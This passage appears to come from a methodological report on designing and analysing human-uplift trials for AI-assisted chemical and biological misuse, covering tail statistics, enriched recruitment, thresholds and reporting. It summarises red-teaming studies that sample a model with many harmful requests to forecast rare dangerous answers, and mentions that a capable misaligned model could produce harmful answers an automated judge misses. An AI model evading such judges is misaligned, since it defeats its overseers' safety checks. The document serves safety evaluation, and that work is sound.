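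$$\text{standard error of } \hat{\xi} \approx \frac{1 + \xi}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The AI arm in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 77 people, so its top tenth would be about eight. If the true shape were zero, the standard error would be $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.35, and a 95% interval would run from about −0.69 to 0.69. With a scale of 10, nobody could beat the threshold by more than 14 points at the lower end of that interval. At the upper end, one in 20 of the people above the threshold would beat it by 100 points or more. The estimate of 116 for the best person in 1,000 would have a margin of error of about 52 points either way, which is more than the estimate's distance from the threshold.

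Researchers need about 100 excesses to reduce the error in the shape to 0.1, which means about 1,000 people per arm if they use the top tenth. Comparing the shapes of the two arms with the same precision would take 2,000 people per arm, because both estimates have errors.

The formula is also too optimistic for small samples. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) reports 13,000 simulations with 20 to 50 excesses, in which the estimated shape was prone to large errors on the low side, especially in the smallest samples. An estimate that is too low makes exceptional results look rarer than they are, which is the more dangerous error in a misuse trial. With very few excesses, the calculation may fail altogether because sometimes no best-fitting curve exists, as *Elemental unbiased estimators for the Generalized Pareto tail* (2013) explains.

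Extrapolation also assumes that the extreme results beyond the data come from the same smooth tail as the ones within it, and a larger sample would not make that assumption true. People who worry about rare large gains fear that a few people will differ in kind from the rest. If AI transforms the abilities of one novice in 1,000, the top 100 in an arm of 1,000 will be almost entirely ordinary good performers, and the fitted curve will describe them. Researchers could raise the threshold until only the transformed people were above it, but on average that would leave one person, and they would need an arm of about 100,000 to get 100.

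### Outcomes with no tail to fit

Many misuse trials don't record results that have a usable tail. A yes-or-no outcome, such as end-to-end success, has no excesses because it doesn't measure degrees of success. Scores with a maximum are only slightly more useful. On OpenAI's ten-point scale, a threshold of 8 leaves only two possible excesses, 1 point and 2 points. The fitted curve would also have a limit near the top of the scale, which would reflect the marking scheme rather than how good a plan could be.

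Graders' errors can also look like exceptional performance. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 really is 30 points better than the rest, and that graders mistakenly give an extra 30 points to one plan in 100. About ten of every 11 outstanding scores would then be mistakes. Errors this large are plausible, since the two panels in Amazon's trial gave very different estimates of the biological plans' chance of causing mass casualties. Such errors have little effect on an average, because generous and harsh marks partly cancel out, but the highest scores are more likely to be generous ones. Having new experts mark the top-scoring plans again, without knowing the first score, would remove many of the errors.

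### Comparing the two arms at an extreme percentile

Some statisticians have adapted extreme-value theory to compare two groups. They estimate an extremal quantile effect, which is the difference between the arms at a very high or very low percentile of the scores. (As with any quantile effect, this equals a percentile of individual gains only under strong assumptions about people's ranks.)

Looking near the top can make a rare group easier to detect. Suppose again that scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 15, and that AI raises the scores of 2% of people by 30 points. For 80% power, a one-sided test at the 5% level would need these numbers of people:

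| What the researchers compare | Difference due to AI | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.6 points | 8,000 |
| 95th percentile | 1.8 points | 4,500 |
| 99th percentile | 4.1 points | 3,200 |

Using the 99th percentile cuts the required sample by more than half, but the trial would still be about 40 times the size of the largest laboratory trial. This reduction also depends on choosing the right percentile in advance. If only one person in 1,000 gained 30 points, the 99th percentile would rise by just 0.2 points.

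A higher percentile might suit the rarer group, but the usual ways of measuring uncertainty stop working there. Yichong Zhang's *Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects* (2018) studies the bottom of the distribution, such as the effect of mothers' smoking on the least healthy babies. The same mathematics applies to the top. Zhang proved that the errors follow a bell curve and the standard methods work when plenty of people lie beyond the percentile. When only a handful do, the errors don't follow a bell curve and the bootstrap fails.

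The bootstrap is a common way to calculate a confidence interval. A computer repeatedly draws a new sample from the trial's participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and records how much the result changes. But each new sample has about a 63% chance of including the top scorer, which leaves the highest score unchanged, so the bootstrap greatly underestimates variation at the very top. In Zhang's simulations, ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true effect up to 18 percentage points less often than they should have. He proposes a different resampling method that corrects this, but it assumes a continuous outcome, which rules out yes-or-no results and coarse grades.

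A percentile beyond the best score in the trial requires extrapolation. Deuber and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, start from a high percentile that the data can support and multiply it by a factor that depends on the shape:

$$q(1-\tau) \approx q(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{\alpha}{\tau}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $q(1-\alpha)$ is the score that a share $\alpha$ of people exceed, $\tau$ is the much smaller share whose cutoff score is being estimated, and $\gamma$ is the shape parameter. If 5% of people score above 60 and $\gamma$ is 0.2, one person in 1,000 should score above $60 \times 50^{0.2}$, or about 131. The researchers make this estimate for each arm and take the difference.

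The method assumes that the shape parameter is positive in both arms. This may be reasonable for an outcome without an upper limit, such as income, but it cannot hold for a score out of 100.

The multiplication causes another problem for graded work. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* that adding 100 points to every score changes this method's estimate, even though AI helped no more than before. Grades for attack plans have no natural zero, so the estimated effect would depend partly on where the experts started the scale. Yu and colleagues solve this by extrapolating from the differences between high scores, which stay the same when every score rises equally. Their version still needs heavy tails, and they demonstrated it with simulated samples of 5,000. *Tail-Calibrated Estimation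 of Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects* (2026) aims to avoid restrictive assumptions about the tail, but no method can replace observations that a trial didn't collect.

Statisticians developed most of these methods for data without random assignment, so a developer could try applying them to data from millions of ordinary users, but people who choose to use AI heavily differ from people who don't. *Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes* (2026) warns that when the groups being compared contain few similar people, the number of useful comparisons can fall drastically in the tail, where data are already scarce.

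### Counting the five best results

With a trial of ordinary size, researchers can do a much simpler check that needs no curve. They see whether the five best results all came from the AI arm. If AI does nothing and the arms are equal in size, the probability of this is about

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 3\%$$

With 77 people against 76, the exact figure is 3.0%, so researchers who chose this check before the trial could treat five out of five as significant evidence that AI helped somebody. If the graders don't know who had AI, their mistakes affect both groups equally, which can hide a real effect but doesn't cause extra false positives.

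The chance of a positive result depends on how many people AI helps. The table assumes 77 people in each arm and an AI model that lifts some of them above everyone else in the trial.

| Share of people lifted above everyone else | Chance that the AI arm takes all five top places |
|---|---|
| 10% | 93% |
| 5% | 52% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 1% | 7% |

This check works better than comparing averages when 5% of people gain a lot from AI. If AI gave those people an extra 75 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15 and no maximum score, comparing averages would detect the effect only about a third of the time. But the check is almost useless if only 1% gain that much, because the AI arm would usually contain one such person or none. A positive result also wouldn't show that large gains were rare, since a model that helped everyone would push its users into the top places as well.

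### Forecasting a model's rare answers

Extreme-value methods have worked better on the models themselves, because researchers can query a model thousands of times at little cost. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, wanted to predict whether a model that behaved safely in a small test would misbehave after release, when it might answer billions of requests.

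Researchers used a model to write 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. For each request, they measured the probability that the model being tested would give a particular harmful answer. Most of these probabilities were tiny but not zero, so a request that a model nearly always refuses may still succeed if somebody repeats it often enough.

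A probability can't exceed 1, so Jones and colleagues converted each one, $p$, into a score with no upper limit, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. They then assumed that the tail of these scores has a shape of zero. In such a tail, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line:

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

where $\psi_n$ is the score that one request in $n$ exceeds. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests raises the expected top score by the same amount, so a developer can use the rise from the top 1% to the top 0.1% to predict the top 0.001%.

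When they used 900 requests to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings, the average error was larger, at 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the top ten.

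Ten scores are only slightly more than the eight from the top of a trial arm. The method works with so few because Jones and colleagues fixed the shape parameter at zero instead of estimating it, then checked the forecasts against tens of thousands of further requests. Nobody has a comparable set of human results for estimating the shape parameter for novices' scores. Researchers can also measure each probability precisely by sending a model the same request repeatedly, because the model doesn't learn from earlier attempts. A volunteer who repeats a task has already had some practice. Even so, Jones and colleagues warn that their forecasts are sensitive to which requests are in the test.

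Most of their forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead estimated the probability of any answer that an automated judge rates as harmful. They used 30% of their 7,725 versions of harmful requests to predict the worst result among the rest, with good accuracy. The judge can make mistakes, however, and they note that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that the judge fails to detect.

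Developers can use such forecasts to estimate how often a model will give out dangerous information, but not what a person could do with it. In the 2025 laboratory trial, some volunteers received wrong advice, and a check for a harmful sentence or keyword wouldn't necessarily catch the errors. A person also asks follow-up questions and has to carry out the instructions by hand, but Jones and colleagues tested only single requests that didn't adapt to the model's replies. They assumed that requests after release would resemble those in the test, though they acknowledge that attackers may change their approach in response to the model. The forecasts also have no internet-only comparison group, so an answer that anyone could find with a search engine counts as much as one that gives a novice a new ability.

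## How can a trial be designed to reach the people who matter?

No analysis can show what AI would do for people who never enrolled, or who enrolled but never learned to use the model well. But researchers can change whom they recruit and what they ask participants to do.

### Recruiting people who are likely to gain

An enriched trial deliberately recruits people thought likely to respond strongly. Take the earlier example of a model that raises high-gain people's chance of success from 5% to 50% and doesn't help anyone else. If one novice in 20 is a high-gain individual, an ordinary trial needs about 1,400 people in each arm. Now suppose the researchers test applicants first, and high-gain people make up 25% of those they accept. The AI arm's success rate would be

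$$p_1 = 0.75 \times 0.05 + 0.25 \times 0.50 = 0.1625$$

This is 11.25 percentage points above the internet-only arm's 5%, and the usual formula gives

$$n = \frac{6.18 \times 0.1836}{0.1125^2} \approx 90$$

people in each arm for 80% power. Fisher's exact test, which is safer with so few successes, would need nearer 110.

For a screening test to raise the share of high-gain people from 5% of applicants to 25% of those who pass, high-gain people must be about 6.3 times as likely as other applicants to pass it.

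| How likely high-gain people are to pass, compared with others | Their share of the trial | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 2.6% | 4,900 |
| Twice as likely | 9.5% | 440 |
| 3 times as likely | 14% | 240 |
| 6.3 times as likely | 25% | 90 |
| 19 times as likely | 50% | 30 |

The main objection to screening participants is that nobody knows what to test for. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* names experience with AI and expertise in the subject as the traits expected to most affect how much a person gains from AI. But Hong and colleagues found no significant effect of either on cell culture, and their estimates suggested that inexperienced people gained more. A trial that accepted only experienced AI users might therefore include fewer people with large gains than one open to everyone.

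Persistence may be a better trait to start with, because researchers can observe it directly. They could ask all applicants to attend for two weeks, which medical researchers call a run-in period, and randomly assign only those who kept coming. This would also reduce dropouts after assignment. But it would require two weeks of wages and laboratory time, and the volunteers would be slightly more experienced by the time they were assigned.

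Screening for laboratory skill has a different drawback. Skilled people succeed more often without AI, so a trial may need more of them to detect the same gain. If the accepted volunteers had a 20% chance of success without AI, and AI raised that chance by the same 45 percentage points for a quarter of them, the trial would need about 180 people in each arm instead of 90.

Screening also requires more applicants than the trial will enroll. If every high-gain person passed the test, 20% of applicants would pass, and researchers would have to test 900 people to fill a trial of 180. If only half of the high-gain people passed, researchers would have to test 1,800. A short test is much cheaper than eight weeks in a laboratory, so screening could still be worth the cost.

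If a trial admits only people who pass a screening test, its result describes only the kind of people who pass. Researchers can partly correct for this by recording how many applicants they tested. If 20% passed and the model raised their success rate by 11.25 percentage points, it would raise the rate among all applicants by at least 2.25 points, as long as it didn't lower the rate among those who failed. Even this figure applies only to people who answer the trial's advertisements, who aren't a random sample of the public.

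Even with enrichment, a trial would often miss the rarest people. The same test would raise the share of a one-in-1,000 type to about one in 160, so an AI arm of 90 people would include at least one only 43% of the time.

### Training people to use the model

Researchers can teach participants to use AI well instead of looking for people who already do. Paskov and colleagues asked 16 practitioners about differences in users' skill. One, who works for an AI company, expected little uplift in a complete novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Others said they tested applicants' skill, gave participants introductory training, or balanced the trial's arms by experience.

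Another practitioner complained that people often confuse two questions: how well users do a task with AI now, and how well they would do it a few years after a model's release, when they had become much better at using it. Safety teams usually care about the second, but a trial with ordinary volunteers measures current performance. Developers who treat the result as a forecast will probably underestimate the risk, which matters most if they are about to release a model's weights.

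A trial could address both questions with two AI arms, one with ordinary users and one with thoroughly trained users. This would add 90 people to the enriched trial. Researchers would need many more people to show that the training itself made the difference, about 360 in each arm if 16.25% of trained users and 10% of untrained users succeeded.

Training can also distort the comparison. A course that uses biology examples may teach some biology, and if only the AI arm takes it, that learning will inflate the model's measured effect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore suggests training both arms. Some practitioners interviewed for that standard had also seen people rely on AI so much that they forgot they could search the internet. A short course may not change habits much, since two in five people in the AI arm of the trial by Hong and colleagues took one and still never uploaded a photograph.

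The tools matter as well as the training. A determined person might use several models to check one another, or software that lets a model watch the laboratory bench through a camera. Righetti notes in his METR post that other people may take months to build such tools after a model's release. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying the tools, the training and the amount of computing power within the trial to find the conditions under which a model becomes dangerous. A drawback is that the trial then measures the combined effect of the model and its tools, though that is still the right quantity to measure if an attacker could get the same tools.

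Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third condition in which the model does the task alone. This is possible only for written or computer-based work, but it costs little. If the model alone scores higher than the AI arm's average, as it did on some of the tests Zhang reports, a better-trained group could probably improve on that average.

### More time and larger rewards

Longer trials give slow learners more time and let people recover from failures. They can also need fewer volunteers. If AI doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial would need about 340 people in each arm. If extra months quadrupled both rates, to 20% and 40%, it would need only about 62 in each arm. But with unlimited time, most people might finish without AI, and the difference between the arms would disappear. Researchers can guard against this by recording how long each person took.

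Long trials are also more easily contaminated, because people in the internet-only arm have more chances to use a chatbot at home. The model may change during the trial too. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed a model refusing far more requests after an unannounced update. A developer could prevent such changes by keeping one version available for the whole trial.

Trials usually use money as a substitute for motivation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests an hourly wage suited to the volunteers' skills, with bonuses for reaching milestones. Large prizes would be affordable because so few people finish. The 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and had nine finishers, so a $10,000 prize for each would have added $90,000, or about 5%. That prize is more than three times what someone would earn from 156 hours at $20 an hour.

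However, a prize that makes volunteers try harder also makes cheating more tempting, and the people most tempted may be those who gain most from AI. In the enriched trial, if one in five high-gain people in the internet-only arm secretly used AI, that arm's success rate would rise from 5% to 7.25%, and the trial would need about 155 people in each arm instead of 90.

Besides blocking AI, practitioners proposed scheduling the two arms at different times and offering an amnesty after the trial so that people could admit to cheating without losing their pay. Some would then exclude people who cheated from the results. This loses part of the benefit of random assignment, because the people left in the internet-only arm are no longer comparable with the whole AI arm. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that the main analysis keep everyone in their assigned arm.

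### Teams and experts

Most volunteers in these trials work alone, but Aum Shinrikyo was a group, and some of the developers' thresholds concern expert teams. Romero-Severson and colleagues isolated their volunteers because they had a lone attacker in mind, and they say a trial about groups should let people work together.

Testing people in teams can make rare large gains easier to detect. If one person in 20 would gain a lot from the model, a random team of three has a 14% chance of including at least one such person. If that person could raise the whole team's chance of success from 5% to 50%, a trial would need about 220 teams, or 670 people, in each arm, which is half as many people as it would need if everyone worked alone. But teammates might ignore that person, and a team's result wouldn't show who had gained, so observers would have to record who used the model and who acted on its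 advice.

The METR post argues that researchers should begin piloting trials with experts now. Righetti considers his own trial of novices informative about other threats, but it couldn't directly show whether AI would help a team of specialists design something new. He expects expert trials to be much harder because specialists are difficult to recruit, success in original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and the work could produce something dangerous, so it needs closer oversight. He still thinks these trials are feasible, and essential for unlikely but catastrophic kinds of misuse, though researchers will need several attempts to get the methods right.

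Starting with small pilots makes more sense than starting with a large trial, because a trial of experts is expensive and the first tasks may be too easy or impossible to grade. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a study of AI in legal work had to use law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. Specialists in dangerous pathogens are far scarcer than lawyers. Anthropic's small trials with PhD-level biologists suggest that trained people can gain a lot from AI when writing plans, which is a good reason to test whether they also gain in the laboratory.

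Experts who are easy to recruit can be the wrong participants for a trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that an AI company's employees may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and that people with security clearances may know far more about the subject. Colleagues may also help one another when they are supposed to work alone.

### Measuring the steps

When few people finish a task, most of the information is in how far the others got. For example, in the ten individual results that Romero-Severson and colleagues published, nine volunteers passed the first day of the first attempt, four of those nine passed the second, and all four passed the third. The second day largely determined who passed all three, and the trial had only four people in whom to test whether AI helped on the third.

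The separate segments they recommend avoid this, because people who fail one step get the materials they need to start the next. If 40% of people pass each of three steps, only about 14 of 90 volunteers would reach the third step in an ordinary trial, while all 90 would attempt it with separate segments. Someone who fails the first step could then still show an enormous gain on the last.

The drawback is that someone who passes each step separately may not be able to complete the whole task. If 40% pass each of three steps, the share who pass all three could be 6.4% if the results are independent, or 40% if the same people pass every time. Researchers can count the people who passed all three, but each of them started every step with good materials, so their mistakes in one step couldn't affect the next.

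Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest making a task harder for the internet-only arm by limiting the time, leaving out some materials or mislabelling samples. This would be easier than finding a task that is already almost impossible without AI. But researchers who choose obstacles because a chatbot can solve them are almost certain to find uplift, so the obstacles should be ones a real attacker would face.

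### Fixing the threshold in advance

Researchers studying exceptional results should decide beforehand what counts as exceptional. Otherwise they can pick a threshold that suits them. If AI makes no difference, the best plan still comes from the AI arm half the time, and a threshold set just below that plan's score would make it look as if only people with AI could reach it.

An exceedance criterion needs a threshold, a reason for it, and a rule for what happens when someone passes it. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers should state which scores would be strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, justify them, and say when they chose them. Publishing the criterion could reveal too much about the task, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes keep confidential registers and review the methods before a trial starts.

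The simplest rule is a tripwire: the developer investigates if even one person in the AI arm passes the threshold. How often it gives a false alarm depends on how many people could pass without AI. If one person in 100 could, an AI arm of 90 would set off the tripwire 59.5% of the time even if the model were useless. If one in 1,000 could, this would happen 8.6% of the time. Researchers couldn't know which case they were in, because an internet-only arm of 90 with no successes shows only that the unaided rate is probably below about 3.3%. A success in the AI arm is therefore a good reason to investigate, but not enough to conclude that the model helped. For that, researchers have to apply the same threshold to both arms and compare the counts.

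### Studying the best performers' records

Trials of AI leave unusually detailed records. The practitioners pointed out that researchers can keep every prompt, answer, revision and use of a tool. When a volunteer passes the threshold, researchers can examine where she got stuck, what the model told her, and whether she could have found the same thing with a search engine. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends adding screen recordings and interviews, since a log doesn't show why she trusted one answer and ignored another.

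Researchers can learn little from the best performer's conversations with the model unless they compare them with other participants' conversations. If people who failed received the same advice, it probably didn't explain her success. Researchers could also run a small follow-up trial on the obstacle she overcame, giving some new volunteers the model and others only the internet. That would test whether the advice helps people in general, though it might not help anyone as much as it helped her.

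Righetti notes that finding where a model gave wrong advice can mean going through hundreds of pages of records. To get more use out of this work, Romero-Severson and colleagues propose using large trials to find exactly where AI helps, then turning those moments into test questions for later models. Testing later models this way would be much faster than repeating the trial, but it would miss new kinds of help that the earlier models couldn't give.

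### What volunteers can't supply

Nobody can recruit people who want to commit mass murder. Paskov and colleagues note that the students, professionals and experts who stand in for them have different motivations, incentives and constraints. Romero-Severson and colleagues think a truly representative sample is probably impossible.

Researchers can ask volunteers to act as attackers, or pay them to try hard, but these are weak substitutes for real motivation. A volunteer whose experiment fails for the tenth time can give up and lose only a bonus, while someone with a lasting grievance might carry on for another year. Payment may also attract people who care mostly about the money and look for the quickest way to earn it. In other ways, volunteers can be more willing than a real attacker, who may fear arrest and may not trust a chatbot whose provider keeps records.

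Screening for violent sympathies wouldn't solve this. People who held such views would have reason to hide them, and the researchers would be teaching useful skills to anyone who admitted them. Ethical rules also limit the sample. Prizes can't be so large that people feel unable to refuse, and novices need constant supervision in a laboratory, which restricts how many can take part.

### One success and a success rate

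Some of these designs are better at showing that something can happen than how often it does. An existence proof is a single case, such as one novice who uses AI to complete a task that nobody like her has completed without it, which refutes the claim that no novice could do it. Researchers don't need a random sample or a large trial to find one. They could hold an open contest, let everyone use the best available models, and study the winner.

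Estimating a success rate requires knowing how many people tried, and an estimate based on one success is very imprecise. If one of 90 people in an AI arm succeeds, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about one in 3,500 to one in 17. For a model with millions of users, those two rates imply very different numbers of people who could succeed.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it can't support |
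|---|---|---|
| One person succeeds with AI, and the records show how it helped | People like her can succeed with this model | How many people like her there are, or that she needed the model |
| One person succeeds with AI at a task known to be impossible for such people without it | The model gave her a new ability | How often it would do so |
| Success rates differ between randomly assigned arms | The model raised the average among people like the volunteers | Who gained, or whether a few gained most |
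| Nobody succeeds in an AI arm of 90 | The success rate among such people is probably below 3.3% | That nobody could succeed |

A success is also stronger evidence than a failure, because there may be many ways to carry out an attack and a trial usually studies one. One success on any route is enough to show that the danger exists, but a practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others.

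### Publishing results so that others can examine the tail

To check any of this, outsiders need every participant's result, the arm each person was in, and traits measured before the trial, such as education and experience with AI. An average and a P value aren't enough. Romero-Severson and colleagues published a table with this information, which clears up how many people succeeded in their internet-only group. Three people completed all the steps, but the final test found the intended protein in only two of their samples. In the AI group, four people completed all the steps, and the test found the protein in three of their samples.

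For a larger trial, a list of scores would let readers see how far ahead the best performers were, count the people above any threshold and apply the methods from the previous sections. Readers would also need to know how closely the graders agreed. The practitioners complained that current reports often omit much simpler facts. One said it was hard to tell from a company's report whether participants had a day or a week to work.

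Publishing a list of scores wouldn't help an attacker, but publishing the highest-scoring plan might. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from it. In a small trial, a participant's age, degree and employer might identify them, so researchers may have to publish broad categories instead.

No finished reporting standard covers these trials. The first version of *STREAM (ChemBio)* applies to tests of models without human participants, and its appendix on trials with people contains only provisional recommendations. *Principles and Guidelines* does cover trials with people. It recommends sharing anonymous data on each participant and having someone independent check the analysis, but nobody has tested whether following its 33 guidelines improves research. It also recommends reporting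 the range of individual effects, which an ordinary trial can't provide. Researchers could instead publish bounds on individual gains, or use a crossover design where the task allows it.

Like *STREAM (ChemBio)*, *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to acknowledge when a trial is too small to answer a question. This statement is most useful if it includes numbers. For the enriched trial with 90 people in each arm, researchers might report that the trial had 80% power to detect a rise in the success rate from 5% to about 16%, but that the power was about 32% if high-gain people made up only 10% of the participants. They would add that the AI arm had a 57% chance of including nobody of a type that occurs once in 1,000 people.
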